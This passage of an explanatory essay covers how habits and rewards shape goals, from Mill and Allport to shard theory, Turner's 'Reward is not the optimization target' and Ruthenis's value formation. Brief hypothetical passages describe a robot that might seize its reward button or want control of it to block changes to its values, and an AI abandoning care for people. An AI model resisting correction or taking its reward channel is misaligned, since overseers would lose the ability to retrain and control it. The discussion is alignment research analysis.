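| Cached values for actions | Raises the value of option 1, which is unavailable | No preference |
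| A model of the task | Raises the value of the green screen, which options 2 and 4 are equally likely to reach | No preference |
| Cached values for goals | Raises the value of aiming for blue | Option 2 |

People tended to choose as if they had cached values for goals. The player learned nothing about the blue screen from the win, so a planner in her place would have had no reason to aim for blue again. An action habit couldn't have been responsible either, because she had to take a different action than before.

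Someone with a cached value for a goal would give mixed results on tests for habit. *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*, by Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024), gives the example of someone with a habit of exercising, who may travel to a gym or look up information about exercise. If a road is closed, she can find another way to the gym. But if exercise stopped benefiting her, she might keep planning to exercise until the cached value had fallen. An experimenter who changed only the route would conclude that her behaviour was goal-directed, while one who devalued exercise would conclude that it was a habit. Ballard and colleagues suggest that addiction can work the same way, since people with a drug addiction may explore new ways of getting the drug.

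Their own experiment tested whether reward has a lasting effect on a goal. Eighty-six people watched moving coloured shapes. On each trial, a symbol indicated whether to judge the colour, shape or direction of movement, and people answered with the same two keys whichever rule applied. For each person, one rule earned a reward on 85 per cent of correct trials, and the other two on 15 per cent. After six blocks of trials and a six-minute break, the experimenters told everyone there would be no more rewards and asked them to keep trying.

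Over the next 192 trials, people's odds of answering correctly were still about 15 per cent higher on the rule that had been highly rewarded than on the others, and they answered 1.7 per cent faster. But they were no worse at following another rule when it alternated with that one. Reward had made one goal easier to carry out without the inflexibility that a habit would have caused.

On each trial, a symbol told people which rule to follow, so the experiment measured how well they carried out a goal, not whether they would choose it. *GOALIATH*, Bernhard Hommel's theory of goal-directed behaviour, raises a wider problem with such tasks. Outside the laboratory, biological drives, acquired needs and a sense of self support people's goals. An experimenter's arbitrary instruction lacks this support, so people may treat it differently from their own goals.

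Past reward can also influence planning before people compare goals, by determining which options come to mind. *Habits of thought generate candidate actions for choice* (Morris, Phillips and Cushman, 2016) reports eight experiments, some on choosing food. People thought of options that had generally been valuable, and each option's value for the current task then guided their choice. Options with a high general value still came to mind even when the task ruled them out.

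Someone cooking for a guest with a nut allergy may think first of her usual peanut noodles. She will reject them, but a suitable dish she rarely cooks may never occur to her. Her choice can be goal-directed and still depend on old rewards, because those rewards affect which dishes she thinks to evaluate.

### When a means becomes an end

A cached value for a goal can explain why someone keeps pursuing it, but it doesn't show whether she wants it for its own sake. John Stuart Mill discussed this in the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1863), where he held that people desire only happiness as an end. An obvious objection is that some people desire virtue for itself.

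Mill replied by comparing virtue with money. Money is worth only what it can buy, yet many people want to have it more than they want to spend it. Their desire for it can even grow while their desire for the things it buys declines. Mill thought they had associated money with getting what they want for so long that having it had become part of their happiness. He thought the same could happen with power, fame and virtue.

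This defence of his theory has a weakness, because if anything people desire for itself counts as part of their happiness, it is hard to see what could show that they desire anything other than happiness. But his psychological claim that a means can become an end through association doesn't depend on that theory.

Later in the chapter, Mill says that a person at first wills something because she desires it. After long practice, she may go on willing it from habit, and may then desire it only because she wills it. He adds that the result of a habit need not be good in itself.

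Cached values can explain part of the desire for money. Each time money leads to something good, some of that value passes back to acquiring money. But a miser never spends, so the cached value of saving should fall with each unrewarded deposit, just as the value of pressing a lever falls when it stops delivering food. If Mill is right that the desire can grow, either having money has become rewarding in itself or something other than a cached value sustains the desire.

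In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the psychologist Gordon Allport drew a general principle from such cases. He accepted that adult motives grow out of earlier ones, but held that they then become independent, as a tree no longer depends on its seed. His opponents traced every adult motive to a few inborn drives, and so attributed the enthusiasm of both the philanthropist and the collector of bric-a-brac to the parental instinct.

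Allport gives the example of a sailor who came to love the sea while earning his living on it. He is now a wealthy banker and doesn't need the work, but he still longs for the sea. Another example is a student who takes up a subject to please his parents and ends up absorbed in it for life. Allport also describes mothers who at first look after an unwanted child only because they fear the neighbours or the law. They come to love the child, and remain devoted even if he grows up to disgrace them.

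Allport drew on animal experiments too. Rats that had learned a task while hungry often kept performing it when full. Other rats kept taking a long path for a time after learning a shorter one. One experimenter put collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, on rats' ears to make the rats scratch and clean them. A month after the experiment began, the rats were still cleaning their ears unusually often, although a microscope showed no remaining irritation.

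A rat that keeps to the long path has only a habit, but the banker has a new goal if he finds new ways to reach the sea, such as buying a boat or moving to the coast. Only a case like his would show that a means has become an end, and Allport relied mostly on everyday examples for such cases.

He later made a similar distinction himself. According to a McGraw Hill study guide, he used "perseverative functional autonomy" for basic behaviours, such as addictive ones, that continue without reinforcement, and "propriate functional autonomy" for interests and values connected to a person's sense of self.

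The psychologist William McDougall had already objected to an earlier version of the idea. If practised activities can acquire a motive force of their own, the most practised ones should have the strongest. People walk, speak and dress every day, but usually for some other purpose.

Allport accepted the point and revised the principle. He now held that a skill provides its own motive only while it is incomplete. A learner is eager to drive, but the eagerness fades once driving becomes automatic. Art, science and love are never complete, so an interest in them can last a lifetime. Allport cited an experiment in which people returned to an interrupted task despite considerable opposition. If he was right, a fully automatic habit is unlikely to produce a new end, but the student's subject can become one because he never finishes learning it.

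Even after this revision, Allport had named the change more than explained it. Many people leave tasks unfinished without feeling any urge to return to them. The principle doesn't predict which students will become absorbed in a compulsory subject, or explain why a means stays appealing when it no longer leads to anything. It also fits some of his own evidence badly, since a rat cleaning its ears isn't perfecting a skill. Shard theory, a hypothesis about how reinforced reflexes grow into values, is a more recent attempt to explain the same change.

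### Inferring a goal from a habit

People may also adopt a goal because they misunderstand a habit. In *A New Look at Habits and the Habit-Goal Interface* (2007), Wendy Wood and David Neal suggested that people have little insight into what triggers their habits, so they infer a motive from their own behaviour, much as they would from a stranger's.

People who notice that they frequently do something tend to conclude that they must have intended it. Wood and Rünger (2016) list this as one of three ways in which habits and goals interact. The other two are that pursuing a goal leads people to repeat a response until it becomes a habit, and that habits then serve as an efficient default alongside deliberate choice.

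Asaf Mazar and Wendy Wood found evidence of such mistakes in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* (2022). In one study, 112 American college students reported on their everyday coffee drinking. The strength of a student's habit predicted coffee drinking at least as well as inner states such as tiredness did. But when the students explained why they drank coffee, they emphasised the inner states.

A mistaken explanation of a habit could turn into a real goal. Suppose a woman always buys coffee at the station on her way to work, mainly because she passes the stall, but believes she does it to stay alert. If she starts cycling to work, the cue is gone and the habit should lapse. But because she believes she needs coffee, she may plan another way to get it, such as finding a café on her new route or buying a machine for the office.

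The coffee study supports the idea that people explain their habits mistakenly, but it didn't test whether these explanations lead them to make new plans. To test this, experimenters would have to change what people believe about why they have a habit, remove its cue, and see whether those who believe they wanted the result look for another way to get it.

### What an intention adds to a goal

A person can have a goal without intending to pursue it. For example, a woman may want to spend Saturday with her sister and also want to spend it finishing a paper, while knowing she can't do both. But she can't sensibly intend to do both.

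Michael Bratman's planning theory, set out in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), treats an intention as a commitment that rules out options a desire alone would leave open. Once the woman has decided to visit her sister, she doesn't reconsider whenever she thinks of the paper. She starts working out how to get there, and she stops considering plans for Saturday that would conflict with the visit.

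James wrote that, in a resolute person, having once decided becomes an additional motive for not changing course. He thought that many people persist in a hasty decision simply because they hate to change their minds.

*Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that current reinforcement learning models can't account for commitments like these. In such models, an agent decides only what to do next, and a long project is a series of these decisions. The agent continues the project because the rewards and its map of its options stay the same. In Bratman's theory, a person can decide now what she will do later and remember that decision as a commitment.

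The paper's test case is an unpleasant task due at the end of the week. The agent can put it off each day from Monday to Thursday, but each delay increases the risk that something will prevent the agent from doing it. The following invented numbers illustrate how commitment could matter. Doing the task causes 5 units of discomfort, and missing the deadline causes 20. Each day of delay brings a 3 per cent chance that the agent will be unable to do the task. Discomfort today counts 1.5 times as much as discomfort in the future.

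On Sunday, doing the task on Monday has a cost of 5. The expected cost of leaving it until Friday is

0.97⁴ × 5 + (1 − 0.97⁴) × 20 ≈ 6.7

so the agent prefers Monday. When Monday comes, the discomfort is immediate and the cost rises to 7.5. Waiting now looks better, and it continues to look better each day until Friday. An agent that had formed an intention on Sunday and didn't reconsider it would have done the task on Monday.

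The conference paper considers three ways in which a reinforcement learning model might explain why people do such tasks early:

- the task wasn't really so costly for them, because people's choices reveal their preferences;
- they take the growing risk into account and adopt a policy of acting early;
- they simulate acting early and store the result in a successor representation, which lets them treat a series of steps as one unit.

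It finds all three unsatisfactory because they still treat every decision as a choice about what to do next and use memory only as a source of information about the world.

The explanation based on risk does work in some cases. If the daily risk in the example were 5 per cent, waiting until Friday would have an expected cost of about 7.8, so an agent that foresaw all four delays would do the task on Monday without any commitment. The problem also disappears if the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, as standard reinforcement learning models do, because its ranking of Monday and Friday doesn't change as Monday approaches. But people often do change their minds when a cost becomes immediate, so a model of human planning needs something that can prevent the reversal. An intention is one candidate, though the paper offers only an argument for it and no new experiment.

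People's commitments can change even when they don't reconsider them. *Beyond Deliberation* describes a woman who decides on a career and never reviews the decision, but finds months later that the career no longer motivates her. It suggests that memory has altered her intention. When her brain replays past experiences at rest, it may lower the value she attaches to the plan, much as imagined actions change cached values in Dyna. Her memories may also take on different emotions, and as their details fade, the plan may become more abstract.

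The paper keeps Bratman's idea that an intention excludes options. A person with a standing commitment usually drops inconsistent options before she estimates their value. Selecting options by value alone wouldn't exclude them, because she might value one highly if she considered it. Habits of thought also narrow the options, as Morris and colleagues found, but they do this by past value, whereas an intention rules out whatever conflicts with it.

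As the commitment becomes more abstract, the options it rules out change. Someone who intended to take one particular job may later remember only that she wanted a certain kind of career, so a similar job elsewhere, which she would once have dismissed, becomes an option. According to the paper, she deliberates again only when such changes are large enough to justify the effort. This resembles Keramati and colleagues' rule for when to plan, applied to deciding whether to keep an old plan.

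### Plans that make a response automatic

People can also use an intention to create a response that works much like a habit. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer distinguishes a goal intention, such as "I intend to exercise more", from an implementation intention, which specifies a situation and a response, such as "If I get home from work, then I will put on my running shoes." The person deliberates once, when she makes the plan, and the situation should then prompt the response without further thought.

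Gollwitzer and Veronika Brandstätter tested this in 1997 by asking students to write a report about how they spent Christmas Eve and send it within two days. About three quarters of those who decided in advance when and where to write it sent it on time, compared with about a third of the others. In 2006, Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of implementation intentions. People who made such plans did better at reaching their goals, by an average of 0.65 standard deviations.

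An implementation intention links a cue to a response without the long practice that a habit requires. Its effect also seems to depend on the goal. In experiments Sheeran, Thomas Webb and Gollwitzer published in 2005, implementation intentions helped people more when they were strongly committed to the goal, and only when that goal was active in their minds. The response should therefore weaken if the goal loses its value, so it wouldn't count as a habit under the devaluation test even though a cue triggers it. It may become a habit after months of repetition, since the runner who puts on her shoes every evening is also getting the kind of practice that forms habits.

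## How could reinforced reflexes grow into planning for what they used to obtain?

Allport's sailor already knew how to plan when he came to love the sea, but a newborn baby or an untrained neural network does not. Shard theory tries to explain how an agent that starts with a few rewarded reflexes could learn to plan, and why it would plan for the things those reflexes used to obtain.

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out the theory in *The shard theory of human values* (2022), an essay on the AI Alignment Forum. Pope was then a doctoral student in computer science, and Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. They use "values" to mean anything that influences a person's decisions in a particular situation, such as the pull of a doughnut when she is hungry. The essay is about people, but both men work on AI safety. When Pope discussed the theory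 on the podcast AXRP (2023), the host, Daniel Filan, introduced it as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

### From grabbing to planning

Pope and Turner make three assumptions about the brain:

- The cortex, the brain's outer layer, starts with mostly random local connections, so people learn most of its circuits instead of inheriting them.
- The brain constantly predicts what it will experience next and learns from its errors, which gives it a world model.
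- The brain also learns from reward. Genes supply a crude reward system, and thoughts and actions that lead to reward become more likely in similar situations.

Genes can build a circuit that responds to sugar on the tongue, because taste buds develop in much the same way in everyone. It is harder to see how genes could build one that responds to the thought of a juice pouch, because each brain learns that concept for itself, and its location in the brain can't be predicted from the genes. Pope and Turner conclude that a liking for juice pouches must be learned.

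Some readers doubted the first assumption because political attitudes, among other things, are partly heritable. The theory's defenders replied that mathematical ability seems to be heritable too, although our ancestors were under little pressure to evolve it. Genes might influence such traits by changing how well particular brain regions learn, or how their connections start out. Heritability is therefore compatible with the theory, but doesn't support it over its rivals.

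The essay's main example is a baby that learns to get juice. At first the baby flails and happens to grab a juice pouch in front of it. The sugar triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens whatever led to the reward. The baby is then more likely to grab the next pouch it sees, but so far it has only a learned heuristic.

As the baby's world model improves, it can represent a pouch that is out of sight behind the baby. If the baby then turns round, it sees the pouch, grabs it and drinks. Reward then strengthens a second rule, which is to turn round when there is juice behind.

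Some invented numbers show why this rule becomes useful only once the baby has a world model. Suppose grabbing visible juice gives a reward of 1, and a reward one step later counts for 0.9 as much. Turning round is then worth 0.9 when there is juice behind the baby and 0 when there isn't. If juice is there half the time, a baby that can't tell when it is there gets 0.45 on average by turning, so it would do better to stay where it is and shake a rattle worth 0.6. A baby that knows from its world model where the juice is can turn when the juice is behind it and shake the rattle when it isn't, which gives an average of 0.75.

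This baby still isn't planning, because it turns based on a belief about where the juice is, without considering what turning will lead to. The next rules in Pope and Turner's account trigger an action when the world model predicts that it will bring juice into view. One such rule can replace many earlier ones. If someone covers the pouch with a blanket, a baby with only the first two rules has to discover by trial and error that lifting the blanket leads to juice, while a baby that can predict what lifting it will reveal can do so the first time.

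Finally, the baby learns to combine several actions, such as crawling to the kitchen, pulling itself up and reaching for the table. Reward strengthens the computations that produced the sequence, including those that selected it because it was expected to lead to juice, so the baby now has a crude planner.

Pope and Turner use "shard" to mean a set of influences on decisions that grew from similar past rewards. The baby's juice shard includes the grabbing reflex, the rule for turning round and the tendency to favour plans that lead to juice. The baby will have other shards too, but it can carry out only one plan at a time. Pope and Turner describe the shards as bidding. When the juice shard is active, it makes the baby more likely to adopt plans that should lead to juice, and perhaps less likely to adopt others. "Bidding" is a metaphor, and a shard need not be an agent with wishes of its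 own.

Suppose the pouch is in a dark room, and the baby can crawl in alone or call for its father. The juice shard gives crawling 3 points, but a fear shard formed by past frights gives it −4, for a total of −1. Calling is a less certain way to get juice, so it gets only 1 point from the juice shard, plus 1 from a shard for company. That makes 2, so the baby calls. If the light is on, the fear shard stays inactive, crawling scores 3, and the baby crawls in. The numbers are invented, and the essay's theory doesn't require bids to be added this way, but the example shows how the same agent can pursue different things in different situations.

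Pope and Turner use this dependence on context to explain why, in Peter Singer's thought experiment, most people would ruin their clothes to save a child drowning in front of them, yet few would donate what the clothes cost to save a distant child. They argue that most of people's rewarding experiences of helping others were face to face, so seeing the child activates shards that a charity appeal does not. This explanation is plausible, but an evolutionary one would also fit, since our ancestors could rarely help anyone they couldn't see.

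The baby plans for what its reflexes used to obtain, like someone with a cached value for a goal. It would find a new route if the juice moved, but if juice stopped being rewarding, it would keep planning for it for a while unless another shard bid against those plans.

### Why the agent would aim at juice instead of reward

Juice and reward always arrived together, so it isn't obvious why the baby should end up planning for juice rather than for reward. Pope and Turner's answer is that credit assignment strengthened the computations active in the baby's brain before the reward, and those concerned a pouch, a blanket and a table. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short notice about the essay, gives a similar example. A friend's smile triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell a joke.

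Turner had made the argument for artificial agents a few weeks earlier, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Such an agent would choose the reward for eating pizza over the pizza itself. Turner argues that training with reward doesn't generally produce agents like this.

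In his example, someone goes out for pizza with friends. She thinks that it will be fun to see them and that the pizza shop is nearby, and she raises a slice to her mouth because she is hungry. The taste triggers reward, which makes some of these thoughts more likely in similar situations. None of the thoughts was about reward, so she doesn't become more inclined to pursue reward as such.

The simplest algorithms of the kind Turner discusses, called policy-gradient methods, change a network after each action roughly as follows:

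change in weights = α × reward × direction that makes the action more likely

The weights are the numbers that determine how the network responds to its input, and α is again a learning rate. Reward appears only as a multiplier that sets how far the weights move. The network doesn't have to represent the reward to learn this way, just as a rat can learn to press a lever without knowing anything about dopamine. Turner suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" implies something the agent must enjoy or want.

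Pope then imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting trash in a can. The robot eventually learns what the button does and considers pressing it. But it has to judge that plan with its existing computations, which favour plans that get trash into cans. It can also foresee that pressing the button would make it more interested in the button and less interested in trash, so it has a reason to leave the button alone. Pope adds that the robot might still want control of the button, to stop anyone from changing its values in a way it would not endorse.

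Turner disputes the objection that training should produce agents that aim at reward because it selects for agents that get a lot of reward, and those that aim at it should get the most. He replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly don't aim at it. He adds that selecting for reward selects equally for whatever always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then agents that seek reward, the goal or red objects will all do equally well. The selection argument therefore doesn't establish that agents will seek reward. But the example gives no reason to think they will seek the goal instead, so Turner still needs his argument about credit assignment.

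Textbooks also contain theorems showing that certain learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the most reward. Turner thinks these theorems are mostly irrelevant to real agents, because they apply only if the agent explores thoroughly enough. If they applied to people, everyone would eventually travel across the world to take the most rewarding drug, but a person who has never tried the drug can decide not to.

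*Two Notions of a Goal* (2025) describes the disagreement by separating the states an agent has learned to aim at from the measure of success that trains those aims. Reward is the baby's measure of success, and having juice is a state it aims at. Once an agent's training has ended, its aims can diverge from the measure of success, because the agent keeps acting but reward no longer changes its aims. The two are harder to tell apart in people, who continue to learn while they act.

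### What if the agent can represent reward?

Turner's argument assumes that the agent's computations were about something other than reward, and he accepts that this may not always be true. If the person with the pizza had been thinking about how rewarding it would be, credit assignment would strengthen those thoughts and make her more inclined to act for the sake of reward. But she would also have had some thoughts about the shop and the food, so reward would not become her only aim.

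A toy agent makes it clearer what this depends on. Suppose it has two internal signals, one for juice and one for expected reward, each equal to 1 when active and 0 otherwise. It multiplies each signal by a weight, adds the results, and grabs with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−sum))

After a rewarded grab, the policy-gradient rule raises the weight of each active signal by α × reward × (1 − p). Let α and the reward be 1, and let both weights start at 0, so p = 0.5.

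If the agent has no signal for reward yet, the first rewarded grab raises the juice weight to 0.5 and leaves the reward weight at 0. If both signals are active from the start, both weights rise to 0.5 and stay equal however long training lasts. But if the reward signal first appears when the juice weight is already 3, the agent is grabbing 95 per cent of the time, and each further grab adds only about 0.05 to each weight, so the reward weight cannot catch up.

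This is close to what Turner expected, which was that an agent would form computations about reward only after it had formed others, so any interest in reward would be secondary. But the result depends on training. If the toy agent sometimes gets reward when there is no juice, only the reward weight grows, and it can overtake the other weight. Turner agrees that a robot that hits its own reward button by chance early in training would become more likely to hit it again. His solution is to keep the button away from the robot until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do.

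People understand reward to some extent, and Turner concedes that they care about it. He guesses that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. By his own definition, a reward optimizer would make the same choice. He still thinks pleasure is only a weak motive for most people, but the example shows that an interest in reward can develop alongside other aims.

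*Reward is not the optimization target* originally claimed that policy-gradient methods strengthen the computations that came before a reward. In November 2022 Turner wrote that this isn't true in general, and he now says only that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. The revision matters because many different internal changes can make grabbing more likely, and some may involve signals that had nothing to do with the first grab. Turner thinks that training builds most easily on concepts the agent already uses. For example, someone who runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can learn to run from large furry animals. This expectation is reasonable, but it is a weaker basis than the original claim for predicting what an agent will aim at.

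A 2023 note limits Turner's argument to model-free policy-gradient methods. Other agents, such as MuZero, are designed to plan for predicted reward. Some critics say people aren't the kind of agent Turner describes either.

The rat experiment supports these critics, because the rats pressed harder for a sodium solution once they needed salt, even though the solution had never relieved such a need before. It isn't obvious why a shard formed by past rewards for drinking when thirsty would become stronger when the rats needed salt. It seems more likely that the rats predicted the salty taste and some inborn system judged that prediction by the body's present needs. If people plan this way too, learned shards are only part of what evaluates their plans, and people's goals can change without any new reward.

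Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed language models, which learn from a huge amount of text before any training with reward. He has since accepted that they may have the concept of reward before that training begins, so the training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the outset. In the toy example, they would correspond to agents with both signals active at the start. He still predicts that training with reward won't by itself make getting reward their main aim.

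### What shard theory may leave out

The juice example relies on conditioning, which is learning from the rewards that follow an action. Psychologists also recognize other kinds of learning, such as imitation and learning from what others say. A man who has never had diabetes might cut down on sugar because his doctor warned him about the disease, and the warning can change what he notices in a shop and which plans he considers. Neuroscientists call attention top-down when a person's aims direct it, as here, and bottom-up when something salient captures it. Critics say that shard theory explains too little about top-down influences.

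In shard theory, shards can affect attention as well as choices, for instance by bringing a memory of juice to mind when such memories have led to juice before. This fits an experiment by Anderson and colleagues (2016), in which colours that had earned people money later captured their attention. The theory also allows a shard for health to steer the man towards plans that avoid the sweet aisle. It is harder to explain where that shard came from, since he has not yet been rewarded for looking after his health. A defender could say that older shards, such as those for pleasing his family or avoiding pain, led him to take the warning seriously. But this would make the theory compatible with almost any way of acquiring a value, and simple reflexes would then explain much less of the result.

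Conditioning also doesn't have to produce anything a planner could use. A person may reach for a juice box automatically without forming an idea of juice as something to pursue. So the step from the second rule to the third, where the baby begins to act on predicted results, most needs evidence. Pope and Turner call their story about the baby detailed speculation.

A commenter on the essay also complained that almost all of its true claims are old and that the new ones seem confused. The idea of competing bids does have precedents. Stephan Guyenet's book *The Hungry Brain* describes how different parts of the brain of a lamprey, a primitive fish, promote different actions, such as fleeing or tracking prey, and a structure called the striatum selects the strongest bid. In 1999 Sutton, Precup and Singh described artificial agents that learn short routines, called options, which a higher-level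 controller can start and stop. The commenter also traced much of the theory to work on the brain as a prediction machine, and worried that the new vocabulary would hide this literature from AI researchers.

Another reader took the resemblance to the lamprey as a point in the theory's favour, because it suggested that Pope and Turner had independently arrived at something neuroscientists already believed. But the lamprey supports only the claim that a brain can choose between actions by something like bidding, not that rewarded reflexes develop into planning or that the resulting plans aim at juice. The commenter's charge of confusion is more serious. It was directed partly at the claim that genes can't attach values to learned concepts. The salt-deprived rats are again a problem for that claim, since an inborn need seems to have changed the value of an outcome they had learned to expect.

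It is also hard to say precisely what a shard is. David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory* (2022), says the research aims to explain the systematic relationships between an agent's reinforcement schedule and the values it learns. A finished theory would let a researcher calculate one from the other, but no formula for this exists yet. Readers asked how many neurons make up a shard, whether neurons can move between shards, and how often neurons in the same shard are active together. The definition doesn't specify any of this, because it identifies a shard by its history and its effect on decisions.

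Supporters reply that even an informal account helps researchers decide what to look for inside a network, namely several influences that different situations activate, instead of a single stored goal. This is useful, but without a stricter definition, almost any behaviour could be attributed to some shard. For example, one could explain why a person eats cake by saying they have a strong cake shard, or why they refuse it by saying they have a strong health shard. To test the theory, researchers would have to predict from an agent's training which of its influences will determine what it does in a new situation.

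### Is long-range planning a social skill?

*Social agency* (2026), an essay Elias Schmied mostly wrote in January 2023, is the most direct challenge to the idea that reflexes generalise into heuristics and heuristics into a general ability to plan. Schmied thinks human long-term planning consists of many separate patterns of behaviour that people pick up from one another, and not mainly by finding out how well the patterns serve their goals. He concludes in a footnote that "shard theory is exactly wrong".

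One of Schmied's examples comes from Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain for clues about AI safety. Byrnes described someone who orders a princess cake in advance because he foresees eating it. Schmied thinks this person learned from others that you can order food far ahead, and that the idea comes to mind when the person thinks about food. Schmied enjoys cake too, but says it has never occurred to him to order food a week in advance. He also thinks most teenagers look at colleges because that is normal at their age, not because they have compared how different lives would turn out in the long term.

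Schmied's main argument is that when a reward is delayed, it is unclear how the brain could credit the action that led to it. If a cake arrives a week after someone orders it, thousands of other actions come between the order and the reward. Shard theory's juice example avoids this problem because the baby drinks within seconds of turning round. Schmied proposes that the brain mostly doesn't learn from such distant rewards. Instead, other people's immediate approval can strengthen a pattern of behaviour long before its results are known. Patterns that happened to work made the people who used them successful, others imitated those people, and over thousands of years human cultures accumulated behaviour that looks goal-directed.

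Delay makes it hard to learn by reward alone, but a world model can overcome some of that difficulty, as it did for Tolman's rats. Someone who learns from a shop's website that a cake ordered today will arrive on Saturday can use that fact in planning, even though no reward ever strengthened it. Schmied again gives a social explanation of how people come to believe such things. He may well be right, but a person who learned from others that orders lead to deliveries can still choose to order because she expects a cake.

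The same distinction applies to an example from a reader of the essay who had recently planned a move to the United Kingdom. He compared visas, worked backwards from travel dates to find when he had to graduate, looked up earlier applications to estimate his chances, and wrote his own with the officials' marking criteria in mind. Schmied replied that he must have absorbed these methods because he wanted to be a diligent or clever person. Even if that explains where the methods came from, his use of them meets all three of Bush and colleagues' conditions for planning.

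Another reader pointed out that a person locked in a room with cards and the rules of solitaire would improve without help. Schmied agreed that people can learn this way when feedback comes quickly. Learning chess may combine instruction and practice. A beginner usually hears from someone else that she should look several moves ahead, then learns by playing which ways of looking ahead work for her.

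Some of Schmied's evidence is weak. He relies heavily on introspection, and people are poor at identifying the causes of their own behaviour, as the coffee drinkers were. He also takes his claim that most people with a drug addiction don't make long-term plans to get drugs as a sign that simple desires don't produce long-range planning. Ballard and colleagues take a different view of addiction, but neither they nor Schmied give a measurement of how far ahead people with an addiction plan.

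Schmied accepts that someone can imagine having her dream job, feel motivated by the thought and work backwards to a plan. But he thinks that people first learn stories about what someone like them does, and then build a fairly general kind of planning out of those stories. Shard theory could accommodate part of this, since approval is a reward and could strengthen a habit of planning as easily as a habit of grabbing. But its proponents would then have to give up the idea that people's long-range planning grew mainly out of attempts to get things like juice.

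In a note added in 2026, Schmied cites language models as support. They pursue goals through long programming tasks and break those goals into smaller ones. He thinks they do this by imitating human planning, and that later training strengthens the patterns that work. Language models can't show whether planning could develop without imitation, because they were trained on many human plans. A network that learns a game from reward alone would be a better test because it has nobody to imitate, although most games are more like solitaire than like choosing a college.

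## Do many learned heuristics merge into one goal?

In shard theory, learning to plan doesn't give an agent a single goal. The baby outside the dark room still has both its juice shard and its fear shard after it has decided what to do. Some researchers think this is only a stage, and expect a good enough planner to work out what its shards have in common and replace them with one goal, or at least far fewer goals.

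In *Value Formation*, Thane Ruthenis (2022) gives a detailed account of how learned heuristics could merge into one goal. He thinks shard theory is basically right about where the process starts, but disagrees with its proponents about where it leads.

### From heuristics to a single objective

The agent in Ruthenis's model already has a world model, which he treats as a network of variables that affect one another. A variable can stand for anything from an atom to a spider. A heuristic recommends actions based on some of these variables. Together the heuristics might get the agent half of the available reward, but the environment is too varied for fixed rules to do well everywhere. Training therefore adds a general search procedure. Given a world model and a target, such as an open door, the procedure returns the actions that should bring the world closest to the target.

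A planner may be unable to aim for reward, the seemingly obvious target, because its world model may not represent whatever determines reward, just as Stone Age people had no concept of genes. Even if it does, the heuristics contain knowledge that the world model lacks. Ruthenis imagines someone resting in a forest at night who becomes alarmed at a crunching noise without knowing why. If a search procedure alone controlled her, and nothing in her world model linked the noise to danger, she would go back to sleep.

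Ruthenis assumes that training is greedy, meaning it makes only small changes that improve performance right away. Suppose an agent scores 50 points using its heuristics. If it switched to a search aimed directly at reward, it would score 30 at first, and 90 once it had relearned the information in the heuristics. Greedy training would never reach 90, because the switch would first lower the score. But it would let the heuristics use the search for their own tasks if that raised the score to 55.

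So the heuristics come to steer the search. Ruthenis thinks people's emotions and instincts work this way. Pain can make people search only for a way to stop it, fear can keep them from considering certain plans, and a sudden threat can make them step back regardless of what they had planned.

The agent then uses the search to study its own heuristics. It notices when each one becomes active, imagines how the heuristic would respond in other situations, and infers what the heuristic was achieving. The woman in the forest may realise that her alarm protects her from ambush by animals. Once avoiding ambush is an explicit aim, she can also watch the grass for movement, or camp away from a waterfall that would drown out other sounds.

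An aim inferred from heuristics in this way need not be to get reward. Good players use much the same heuristics whatever they hope to gain from chess, so those heuristics would reveal only the aim of winning at chess.

Ruthenis calls the last step value compilation. If two aims both serve to control some third thing, the agent adopts the third and stops caring about the original two. In one of his examples, a vain man who grew up with expensive cars and silk pillows concludes that he really valued status, and would now happily exchange the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne.

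An agent keeps aims that have nothing to do with each other, such as a taste in fruit and an opinion about the Oxford comma. When aims conflict, it can weigh them by how strongly each heuristic responds, or break one down into the aims it serves. For example, a smoker who worries about his health might realize that he smokes to relax and to feel cool, and that a stylish fidget toy would serve both purposes. Repeating these steps leaves the agent with fewer, more abstract aims, and perhaps only one.

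The result can depend on the order in which the agent combines its aims. Suppose a man likes looking at spiders, likes reading about them and wants to flee when one is near, all with equal strength. If he lives where spiders are rare, he may combine the first two into a general liking for spiders, about twice as strong as his fear. If he later moves somewhere full of them, he may suppress the fear or decide that he likes spiders from a distance. If he had felt all three from the start, he might instead have concluded that spiders are interesting but unpleasant.

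This worries Ruthenis because an AI that started out caring about people might decide that it values them only as an example of something more abstract. It could then give people up as easily as the vain man gave up his cars.

### Does an agent lose by keeping many goals?

Ruthenis argues that an agent with many unmerged aims would be open to exploitation. He doesn't work through an example, but the standard one is an agent that prefers A to B in one context, B to C in another, and C to A in a third, and will pay $1 for each swap. It starts with A, and a trader offers it C for A, then B for C, then A for B. After three swaps it has A again and is $3 poorer. An agent with one consistent ranking would have refused at least one of the swaps.

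To lose money this way, the agent must meet the contexts in the right order and keep receiving offers. A competitor who had studied the agent could arrange this, but otherwise the cycle may rarely occur. An agent that completed the cycle once every 1,000 decisions would lose an average of 0.003 per decision. If checking each choice against a single ranking took time worth 0.01, the agent would lose less by remaining exploitable. Keramati and colleagues' rule for when planning is worthwhile applies here too.

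An agent can also have good reason to trade in a cycle. A woman who pays to exchange her skis for a bicycle every spring, and back every autumn, ends each year with the same skis and less money. But she has skied all winter and cycled all summer, and her preferences are consistent once we account for the season. The agent with A, B and C has been exploited only if the swaps gave it nothing worth the price.

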